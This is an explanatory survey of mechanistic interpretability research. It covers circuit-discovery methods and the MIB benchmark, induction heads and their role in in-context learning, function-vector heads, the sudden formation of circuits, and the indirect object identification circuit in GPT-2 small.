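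ACDC tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely, and its results depend on the threshold, the metric and sometimes the order in which it visits the edges. Order can matter in the OR example because removing the first sub-circuit ACDC visits changes nothing, so ACDC discards it. Removing the second would then change the output, so ACDC keeps it, and the resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete.

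Edge attribution patching (EAP), a method from Syed and colleagues, computes an attribution score for every edge and keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores. It matched known circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, with far less computation. EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients, found more faithful circuits than EAP on several tasks, though exact patching sometimes did better than both. *EAP-GP* (2025) uses a different path between the two prompts to try to avoid saturated gradients. On a task about countries and their capitals, with 0.8% of edges kept, it scored 83%, compared with 75% for EAP-IG and 44% for EAP.

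Methods that score edges separately can handle redundancy worse than ACDC. We can write the OR as $M = a + b - ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are 1 if the corresponding sub-circuit works and 0 if it doesn't. In the clean run both are 1. Corrupting either one alone leaves $M$ at 1, so exact patching scores both at zero, and a search that keeps only high scores discards both. EAP also scores both at zero, because the gradient for $a$ is $1 - b = 0$ and the gradient for $b$ is $1 - a = 0$. EAP-IG instead averages the gradients as $a$ and $b$ move together from 0 to 1. Each average is one half, so the search can keep both sub-circuits. EAP-IG can therefore find a better circuit than exact patching, even though it was designed to approximate exact patching.

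Learned masks also cover all edges together. They give each edge a number between 0 and 1, which sets the mix of clean and corrupted activation passing along it. Training adjusts these numbers, with the model's weights frozen, to keep the KL divergence low and as many of the numbers as possible near 0. Rounding the numbers at the end gives the circuit. Each behaviour requires a new training run, and some versions of the method need too much memory for larger models.

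Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, tried to avoid starting again each time by training a single reinforcement-learning agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small. EAP-IG first reduces the graph to its 3,000 highest-scoring edges. At each step the agent can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, cut all remaining edges out of one component, or stop. After each cut, one batch of patched runs measures the new faithfulness. The reward is the change in

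$$\Phi = w\Big(1 - \frac{k}{3000}\Big) - \lambda \max(0,\ \tau - f)$$

where $k$ is the number of edges left, $f$ a faithfulness score based on KL divergence, and $\tau$ here the target for that score. The weight $\lambda$ is large compared with $w$, so removing edges pays only as long as the circuit stays faithful enough.

Khadka trained the agent on four variants of each of three tasks, then tested it on seven new behaviours. Without further training, the agent found reasonably faithful circuits for the new behaviours, and a short additional training run on each behaviour improved the circuits. The table shows the number of edges each method needed to reach a faithfulness of 0.9 on four behaviours. The agent received the additional training for the last two behaviours.

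| Behaviour | ACDC | EAP-IG | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Indirect object | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Gendered pronoun | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Simple syllogism | 108 | not reached with 3,000 | 290 |

ACDC found the smallest circuits on nine of ten behaviours, using 3,400 to 19,900 forward passes for each. EAP-IG needs only a few passes to compute its scores, and it did well when a behaviour depended on a few edges but badly when it depended on many. MechRL used about 2,500 passes per behaviour, but training the agent took about 600,000. On these figures, the agent would have to find circuits for roughly 100 new behaviours before it used fewer passes in total than ACDC. The additional training, at about 40,000 passes per behaviour, would eliminate that saving.

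The agent learned more than the ranking it started from. On nine of ten behaviours, its circuit was at least as faithful as one made of the same number of top-scoring edges. But it can't recover edges that the first filter removes. Khadka had to leave out induction because, in GPT-2 small, the filter had to keep about 16,000 edges before they contained a faithful circuit.

### Standing on the MIB benchmark

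MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares search methods on indirect object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, in four language models. Any single circuit size could favour one method, so Mueller and colleagues measure the normalised score $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. From these they estimate two areas:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

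where $C_k$ is the method's circuit with a fraction $k$ of the edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when the circuits do the task well, even if they do it better than the model. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower when they match the model, including its weaknesses, so it is the better measure for explaining what the model does. The table gives some CMD scores, with a dash where the method was too expensive to run.

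| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| EAP, resample ablation | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – |

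EAP-IG had the best average on both measures. Methods that select whole nodes did badly, partly because including a node means including all its outgoing edges. Resample ablation did better than mean ablation, but this is less informative because the benchmark tests circuits with resample ablation.

Exact edge patching was best in GPT-2 small and poor in Qwen. It also scored 0.28 on a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. Guessing would score about 0.5 on that model, and EAP-IG scored 0.71. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was so slow, which may partly explain the poor results. They also note that the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together, as in the OR example. MIB's published comparison doesn't include ACDC, and MechRL has been tested only on GPT-2 small, so neither is ranked here.

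Later entries improved on these results mainly by combining or filtering existing scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from three versions of EAP and a learned mask. On the name task in GPT-2 small, this gave a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. A CPR that far above 1 means the circuits favoured the right name much more strongly than the model does, so the increase is not evidence that they match the model more closely.

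Another team recalculated EAP-IG scores on resampled training examples, dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign, and reserved a share of each circuit for edges with positive scores. Its circuits had a CMD of 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen, but 0.45 on multiple-choice questions in Llama 3.1 8B, where EAP-IG's had 0.14. A third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. Its circuits had a CMD of 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen.

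## Induction heads: how they work and what they explain

A model performs induction when it predicts B after a text of the form "A B … A". In a transformer with two layers and no MLPs, induction needs only two heads, and researchers can trace it through the weights. Elhage and colleagues described this circuit in 2021 and named its second head an induction head, by analogy with inductive reasoning, in which B will probably follow A again if it did before. This rule works for any A and B, so a model can apply it to pairs of tokens that never appeared in its training data.

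### Two heads and a repeated word

Given the text "red fox ran past a red", with one token per word, a model should predict "fox" next. A previous-token head, in an earlier layer, attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current position's residual stream. The stream at "fox" then encodes both the current token, "fox", and the previous token, "red".

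The induction head is in a later layer and makes the prediction at the final "red". Its query encodes the current token, and its keys encode what the previous-token head wrote at each position, so the query for "red" matches the key at "fox". Suppose a matching key scores 4 and every other key scores 0.

| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position | Score | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
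| 1 | red | nothing | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | fox | red | 4 | 0.92 |
| 3 | ran | fox | 0 | 0.02 |
| 4 | past | ran | 0 | 0.02 |
| 5 | a | past | 0 | 0.02 |
| 6 | red | a | 0 | 0.02 |

The attention to "fox" is $e^4/(e^4 + 5) = 54.6/59.6$, or about 0.92. The OV matrix then copies the attended token to the output. If full attention to a token adds 5 to its logit, "fox" gains about 4.6 and no other word gains more than 0.2. Longer texts need larger scores because the attention is divided among more positions. With 511 other positions at a score of 0, a score of 4 would give "fox" an attention weight of only 0.10, while a score of 10 would give it 0.98.

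The two heads interact through key composition. Leaving out normalisation and the usual scaling, the induction head's score from position $i$ to position $j$ is

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1}$$

where $x_i$ and $x_{j-1}$ are token embeddings, $W_{QK}$ belongs to the induction head and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ to the previous-token head. If every token had its own orthogonal unit vector, and the product of the two matrices were four times the identity matrix, the score would be 4 where the tokens match and 0 elsewhere, as in the table. Trained weights are messier, but Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, could still detect the pattern. They checked whether this product, expressed in terms of tokens, had large positive eigenvalues, which indicate that it tends to match a token with itself. In small models without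 MLPs, the result agreed well with how the heads behaved.

In a comment published with the work of Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes a more direct test done there. Researchers replaced each head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one token back avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact matches avoided about 65%, and allowing for matches of two tokens in a row, as in "A B C … A B", avoided another 10%. These patterns leave about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained, even in a two-layer model.

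### Why one layer is not enough

In the standard architecture, a head's attention score depends only on the residual streams at two positions. Before the first layer, the stream at "fox" contains nothing about the word before it. The right continuation of "red fox blue hen red" is "fox", while that of "blue fox red hen red" is "hen". At the final "red", a head in a one-layer model must give "fox" the same score in both texts, because it is the same token at the same position, and the same is true of "hen". The ratio of its attention to the two words therefore stays the same, although the right answer changes. Attending to the earlier "red" doesn't help, since nothing at that position indicates which word comes next.

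### Recognising induction heads by their behaviour

MLPs make it much harder to read the mechanism from the weights, so for larger models Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads as heads that show two behaviors on random tokens. The first is prefix matching, where the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. To score this, they repeated a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and averaged the attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. The second is copying, where the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to. They scored copying from −1 to 1.

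The tokens have to be random because otherwise a head could succeed by attending to words that plausibly come next, whether or not anything had repeated. The definition also doesn't specify a mechanism. For example, some induction heads in GPT-2 seem to use pointers to positions instead of matching token identities.

Heads that match prefixes are easy to find. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found one in each of eight small open models, all with scores of at least 0.87, where a random head would score about 0.011. These heads also depend on earlier heads, as the two-layer account predicts. In a model studied in *What Survives the Reset* (2026), removing both previous-token heads lowered one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01.

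### The case for a larger role

Copying repeated text is a modest ability. What made induction heads famous was a much larger hypothesis from Olsson and colleagues, that such heads might produce most of the in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's use of information in its prompt to make better predictions, without any change to its weights. They measured it with the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token:

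$$\text{in-context learning score} = \text{loss at token 500} - \text{loss at token 50}$$

The score is an average over many texts, and a more negative score means the extra context improved the model's predictions more. A score of −0.4 means that, on a geometric average, the model assigned the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many points in training, ranging from one-layer models to one with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the score, which is how far the loss at token 500 falls below the loss at token 50, changed abruptly. It stayed under 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, reached about 0.4 by 5 billion, and remained there for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss curve had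 a small bump there, the only place where it did not flatten steadily. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change. None of these changes occurred in one-layer models.

The change in predictions also appeared to come from induction heads. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which had appeared earlier in the text. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

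This timing is the first of six arguments for the hypothesis, but alone it is only a correlation. The models may have learned at that point to compose heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads along with other useful circuits. The largest models also had only 14 or 15 snapshots from all of training, so two changes could look simultaneous when they were not.

The second argument comes from an experiment that altered the architecture. Each head got a learned number $\alpha$, which the sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts to a value between 0 and 1, and which mixes each position's key with the key of the position before it:

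$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

With this change, a key can carry the identity of the preceding token without help from an earlier head, so a single layer can perform induction. If induction heads drive the improvement, one-layer models with the change should show it too, and they did. Two-layer models showed it earlier than before. If induction heads were only one of several major causes, we would expect only part of the improvement to come earlier. But the experiment covered only one- and two-layer models, so it mainly shows that induction is the simplest way for a transformer to gain this much from its context.

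The third argument, from ablation, has the strongest evidence. In more than 50,000 runs, Olsson and colleagues set one head's output to zero while holding the attention patterns of later heads fixed. In small models without MLPs, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. Because the attention patterns are fixed, this method can't detect what previous-token heads contribute to the keys of later heads. The results are harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because zero ablation can also disrupt the MLPs. The compute needed for a full set of ablations grows faster than the size of the model, and they ran none on the large models.

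For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies on examples as its fourth argument. Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token test and also did more abstract work. One helped with translation between English, French and German by attending to the word in an earlier sentence that had the same meaning as the next word. Another worked on lists in which each line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, followed by a colon and a number for the type of pair. At the colon, this head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type, even when those lines shared no words with the current one.

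The fifth argument explains how this could happen. An induction head finds an earlier case like the present one and copies what came next, much as a nearest-neighbour algorithm does. If its queries and keys encode meanings instead of exact tokens, the head can match similar words as well as identical ones. The sixth argument, from continuity, is that small and large models went through the same changes in the same way, so the simplest explanation is that the mechanism is the same. Olsson and colleagues admitted that large models have room for other kinds of composition, which could form at the same time and matter more than induction heads.

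They graded the evidence as follows.

| Claim about induction heads | Small, no MLPs | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Later evidence complicates the middle column. In Pythia 70M, one of the eight models in *Reading Without a Reader*, ablating the top induction head lowered a score for completing copied text by 1.41, while ablating the MLP in the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The head clearly matters, but in a model with MLPs even plain copying relies on more than attention heads.

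### Falling loss and learning from examples

"In-context learning" also commonly means learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", a model should answer "Lima". Researchers call this few-shot learning and measure it by accuracy. An induction head can't supply the answer by literal copying, because "Lima" doesn't appear in the prompt.

Olsson and colleagues knew of both meanings and chose falling loss because it doesn't depend on a particular choice of tasks. But their score was nearly the same for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. If a small model's loss falls from 4.0 at token 50 to 3.6 at token 500, and a large model's falls from 2.5 to 2.1, both score −0.4, although the large model predicts far better at every point. Large models gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement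 begins, so the score doesn't capture much of what makes them better.

Measured in-context learning can improve even when a model gets worse. In the small models, ablating most of the non-induction heads increased it, probably because the ablations damaged ordinary prediction and left more room for context to help.

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters to a "grown" model, which started training with four layers and repeatedly duplicated some of them, and a "looped" model, which runs a block of layers twice on every pass. The looped model's loss fell more between tokens 50 and 500 than the ordinary model's, but it was still higher at the end of the text. The looped model gained more from the context partly because its loss was higher early in the text.

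### Function-vector heads

In 2023, Todd et al. and Hendel et al. found that models compress a task, such as naming capitals, into a vector. Adding this function vector to the activations makes the model perform the task on a prompt without useful examples. The attention heads that carry it, called function-vector heads, are an alternative to induction heads as an explanation of few-shot learning.

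To find them, researchers first record a head's average output $\bar a$ over prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, as in "France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris, Peru:", and insert the average into the model's run on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$. The head's score is the increase in the probability of the right answer $y$:

$$S = P(y \mid \tilde p,\ a := \bar a) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

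If inserting the average raises the probability of "Lima" from 0.10 to 0.25, for example, the score on that prompt is 0.15.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common, and in the other five the two groups overlapped by 5 to 15%. The two scores were still correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads.

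This correlation probably confounded earlier studies. According to Yin and Steinhardt, two of these studies, one on a model with 66 billion parameters, found that removing induction heads lowers few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt found the same when they chose which heads to remove by induction score alone, but some of those heads were also good function-vector heads. They therefore repeated the experiment, keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they ablated function-vector heads.

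With this control, the results differed between the two measures of in-context learning. On 19 few-shot tasks, ablating function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy, while ablating induction heads had little effect. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads had about the same effect as ablating random heads. The second measure was the fall in loss between tokens 50 and 500. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected it more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models tested, ablating either kind of head affected this measure little more than ablating random heads did. That fits poorly with the strong effects Olsson and colleagues found in small models, though the two studies used different models and kinds of ablation.

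Kapl and colleagues repeated the comparison in October 2026 on their three 3-billion-parameter models and found the same split in each. They also ablated 9% of heads and measured the damage at each position in the text. The damage from ablating function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from ablating induction heads kept growing with position. This makes sense if searching the context for an earlier match becomes more useful as the context grows.

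Whether induction heads or function-vector heads matter more also depends on how a model gets its depth. In the grown and looped models, removing induction heads eventually hurt predictions late in the text more than removing function-vector heads did, but this never happened in the ordinary model. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network, so duplicating layers had multiplied circuits that formed early.

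The large hypothesis is probably wrong about few-shot learning in models with more than about a billion parameters, since a model can lose its pure induction heads and still learn tasks from examples. Olsson and colleagues meant falling loss, however, and induction heads do contribute to that in models of up to 7 billion parameters. None of these studies has shown that induction heads contribute most of the effect, only that they matter more than function-vector heads, which is a much weaker result.

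Induction heads may still be important for few-shot learning as a stage in training. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept rising afterwards. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

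Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps a model learn something more effective, and that some heads then abandon induction. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never had a high induction score. They also consider that the heads whose induction scores fell may perform both functions at once, and that the scores fell only because the heads' attention has to serve several purposes. In that case, function-vector heads with no induction behaviour should matter less, but ablating them did serious damage. One could test the first explanation by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form.

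### Why the heads form suddenly

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why a model can improve abruptly even though training changes its weights in small steps. They used two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The labels were random for every input, so the model could find the right one only by using the earlier part of the input. For a long time it gave equal weight to the two labels present and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose rapidly to 99.99%.

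Their explanation is that several parts must work together before any of them is much use. With single numbers in place of the vectors they used, a toy version has three parts $a$, $b$ and $c$ and the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$$

Gradient descent raises $a$ at a rate of $bc(1 - abc)$. If all three start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01, and progress is slow until they have all grown. If $b$ and $c$ are already at 1, the rate is 0.9. It then declines smoothly as $a$ approaches its target, with no plateau or sudden change.

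Singh and colleagues tested this on the real network by clamping some activations, throughout training, at the values a finished circuit would produce. They identified three parts the model must learn: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, matching the induction head's query to its keys, and copying the attended label to the output. The sudden change came after about 200,000 training steps with nothing clamped, and after about 75,000 with the previous-token part supplied. When only the copying was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the start, as the toy version predicts. It fell almost as smoothly when only the matching was left.

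The three parts also explain why the data affect when induction heads form. The heads formed later when the data had more kinds of character, which made matching harder, or more labels, which made copying harder. Earlier accounts focused on matching and generally treated copying as easy.

The network formed several induction heads, although one would have been enough. The strongest reached 98% accuracy when it was the only one left in its layer, and the others together reached about 98% without it. Ablating any single head therefore had almost no effect, as in the OR example. Networks restricted to one head in the second layer still learned the task, but more slowly.

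In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (November 2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues derived the order in which the parts form. Their model has two layers, no MLPs, and a residual stream that stores each layer's output separately instead of adding it to the rest. It must label an item using $N$ earlier item-label pairs. They proved that, if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, 19 numbers describe the weights throughout training. In experiments, only three of these numbers grew large, and training those three alone gave nearly the same result. The three numbers control the same three operations that Singh and colleagues had isolated.

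The parts form in the reverse of the order in which the finished circuit uses them. At first, the second layer attends to everything equally and returns an average of the context. With $N$ item-label pairs in the context, the right label makes up about $1/N$ of that average, which is enough for the model to learn to copy it to the output in a time proportional to $N$. Next, the second layer learns to match, using a weak signal that the untrained first layer already carries from each item to its label. That signal is also diluted by a factor of about $N$, so learning to match takes a time proportional to $N^2$. Attention to the previous token develops last, and quickly, because by then improving it directly improves the answer. The total time also grows with $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs makes the circuit take about four times as long to form.

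In their proof of these times, Muşat and colleagues assumed that only the three numbers can change, that all inputs are orthogonal, and that the question always concerns the last pair. Their experiments matched the predictions but used the same simplified model. Whether the order holds in language models trained on text remains to be tested.

*What Survives the Reset* measures how much a model benefits from having the induction circuit early in training. Models given a short first round of training on natural language had 45% lower perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the average loss) after 10 million words of the main training than models that started from random weights. Transplanting only the induction circuit and the components that feed it into a random model recovered about 80% of the benefit at 30 million words. By 300 million words, the advantage from the full first round had shrunk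 to 1%, which suggests that a model with enough data soon learns what it needs without the transplant.

### Several sudden changes when there is nothing to copy

In all these experiments, the answer is in the context, so copying it is enough. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, designed a setup where copying is not enough. They defined three tasks, each assigning its own labels to the same 64 classes of item. The model received four labelled items from one task and then a new item, which it could label only by working out which task was in use. This setup is closer to the example with capital cities.

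A two-layer attention network with one head per layer and a final MLP learned this in three jumps. It first ignored the examples and relied on what it had memorised about the new item, which left it with three possible labels and an accuracy of 30 to 40%. It then used the labels in the context, but not the items they belonged to, and reached about 75%. Finally, its first layer learned to combine each item with its label, as a previous-token head does, and accuracy rose to 100%. When there was only one task and the item did appear among the examples, the usual induction circuit formed in a single jump.

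The middle stage seems strange, because a label without its item appears to carry no information about the task. A simplified version with two tasks shows why it helps. Suppose there are $K$ classes and $K$ labels, each task gives every class a different label, and no class appears twice in one prompt. The new item has two possible labels, one from each task. If one of them is already in the context, it belongs to another item in the current task, so it must be wrong. With four examples, this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$. The model is then certain of the answer, and otherwise it guesses, so its accuracy is

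$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

This gives a predicted accuracy of 79% for 8 classes and 56% for 32. Networks restricted to this strategy matched these figures almost exactly. The strategy may also explain why giving the examples random labels often reduces language models' few-shot accuracy only slightly. In the small network, accuracy on shuffled labels rose at the same stage.

With two heads per layer, accuracy rose fairly smoothly instead of in jumps. One head kept using memorised labels while the other developed the full circuit. The attention patterns still changed abruptly, so a smooth training curve in a large model could hide circuits that form suddenly.

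Minegishi and colleagues looked for the final circuit in GPT-2 XL, using prompts with two labelled film reviews and a third to classify. Attention from labels to their reviews was strongest in early layers, and attention from the end of the prompt to the labels was strongest in middle and later layers, the same order as in the small network. They didn't ablate any of these heads, so although the attention patterns are similar, it is still unknown whether the model classifies the reviews this way.

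## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

Induction heads are also part of the larger circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The main clause repeats the subject, John, so the next word should be the indirect object, Mary. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit for this task from the output back to the names.

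They generated their sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, with the names in either order. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the wrong one on average, and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the average probability of the right name was only 49%. The wrong name was usually far less likely than the right one, so roughly half the probability went to words other than the two names.

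For patching, the researchers paired each sentence with one of the three-name sentences they also used for mean ablation, such as "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The next word should still be a name, but no single name is correct, so patching a head from this prompt removes its information about which name to choose.

### Tracing the answer back to the names

Wang and colleagues started at the final "to", where the model makes its prediction, and used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the logits. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference, while replacing the output of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

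Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are the name movers, and on average they give 0.59 of their attention to the correct name. Across 500 sentences, the more attention a head gave a name, the more it wrote in the direction that raises that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). To test whether these heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

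Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are the negative name movers. They also attend to names, but they lower the logits of those names. When the researchers reversed the sign of the OV matrix, these heads passed the same copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

The researchers next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary". Their values mostly copy a name, and their keys at "Mary" can't reflect the repetition of "John", which comes later. That leaves their queries at the final "to". By path patching into these queries, the researchers identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, whose attention to the second "John" averages 0.51. When the researchers patched all four, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". They therefore named these heads S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject.

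These heads could be passing on either of two signals. A token signal would reduce the name movers' attention to the name "John", and a position signal would reduce their attention to the place where "John" first appeared. Both signals have the same effect in an ordinary prompt, so the researchers constructed sentences that separate them. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" repeats the same name but first mentions it where "Mary" was in the original prompt. When the S-inhibition heads' outputs from this sentence are patched into the original run, the token signal still reduces attention to "John", but the position signal now reduces attention to the place where "Mary" appears. The table shows the logit difference for each combination.

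| Token signal against | Position signal against John's place | Position signal against Mary's place |
|---|---|---|
| "John" (as normal) | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| "Mary" | 1.77 | −3.16 |

The two effects roughly add up:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is normal and −1 if it is inverted, and $t$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the three rows. Position matters more than twice as much as the name itself. The sentence with the names swapped has $p = -1$ and $t = 1$, so the formula predicts −1.32. The measured value was −0.99. The exact form of the position signal is still unknown, but it probably encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John", because patching from sentences with longer openings left the logit difference unchanged as long as that distance stayed the same.

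The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" but pass on the position of the first, so earlier heads must have brought that information to the second "John". Path patching into the S-inhibition heads' values at the second "John" identified four such heads. Two are duplicate-token heads (0.1 and 3.0), which attend from the second "John" to the first, and two are induction heads (5.5 and 6.9), which attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John".

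To test whether these four heads supply the position signal, the researchers patched in their outputs from sentences with altered positions. This produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads directly. When they changed the repeated name but kept the positions, the effect was less than 8% as large. The four heads therefore supply the position signal but almost none of the token signal, which the S-inhibition heads can presumably read from the second "John" itself.

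Finally, the induction heads depend on their keys at "went". Wang and colleagues found the previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11, by path patching into these keys. The early heads evidently do the same jobs outside this task. When tested on repeated sequences of random tokens, heads 2.2 and 4.11 had the highest previous-token scores in the model, 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for induction, and 0.1 and 3.0 were among the top three for attending to an earlier copy of the current token.

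### Running the circuit on one sentence

We can now run the circuit forward on the Mary-and-John prompt. Counting from 1, the names are at positions 2, 4 and 10, "went" is at position 5, and the final "to" is at position 14. The three heads in brackets have less distinct attention patterns and act mainly through the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

| Heads | Active at | Attend to | What they do |
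|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token: 0.1, 3.0 (0.10) | second "John" (10) | first "John" (4) | Record where the name appeared before |
| Previous-token: 2.2, 4.11 | "went" (5) | first "John" (4) | Record that "went" follows "John" |
| Induction: 5.5, 6.9 (5.8, 5.9) | second "John" (10) | "went" (5) | Add to the record of where the name appeared before |
| S-inhibition: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" (14) | second "John" (10) | Steer the name movers' queries away from "John" and its first position |
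| Name movers: 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" (14) | "Mary" (2) | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers: 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" (14) | names | Lower the logits of those names |

The circuit works by elimination. It detects that "John" occurs twice, suppresses attention to "John", and copies the remaining name, without determining who received the drink. The induction heads have an unusual role, because the circuit uses their output to indicate a position rather than to predict "went" again.

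### The discovery of the backup heads

Most roles in the circuit have several heads, so Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail. When they repeated the path patching without these heads, they found other heads writing the right name directly to the output.

They selected the eight strongest of these that had no other role in the circuit and called them backup name movers. Four of them, 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, already behave much like weak name movers in the intact model. The other four are more varied. For example, 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both people and copy both names. The negative name movers also suppressed the right name less, and 10.7 began to promote it.

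### The circuit's scores and a predicted failure

The circuit has 26 heads, including the backups. When the researchers mean-ablated all the other heads, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, with an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some barely exceeded that.

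A smaller circuit, which left out the negative heads, the backups and the three heads with indistinct attention patterns, scored even closer to the model, with a difference of 0.1. But the OR problem appeared when the researchers removed the name movers from both, because the model still had its backups and the smaller circuit had none.

The full circuit did better on completeness but still failed the hardest test. For sets of heads chosen by greedy search, the incompleteness score reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit must therefore be missing something that matters when particular heads are knocked out together. One such set consisted of heads 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2, which come from three different groups. Nobody has explained what these sets have in common.

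Wang and colleagues also kept every MLP intact when they measured these scores. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing the first reversed the model's preference between the names. Removing all the later MLPs together also reversed it, giving a logit difference of −1.1. So the later MLPs must collectively do something essential, which Wang and colleagues left to future work to identify. They also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", or how the induction heads produce a position signal.

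A good account of a mechanism should predict when the mechanism will fail. If the model finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. As a control, they instead added a similar sentence about John, which kept the prompt the same length but left "Mary" as the only name that appeared once.

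| Prompt | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 23.4% |

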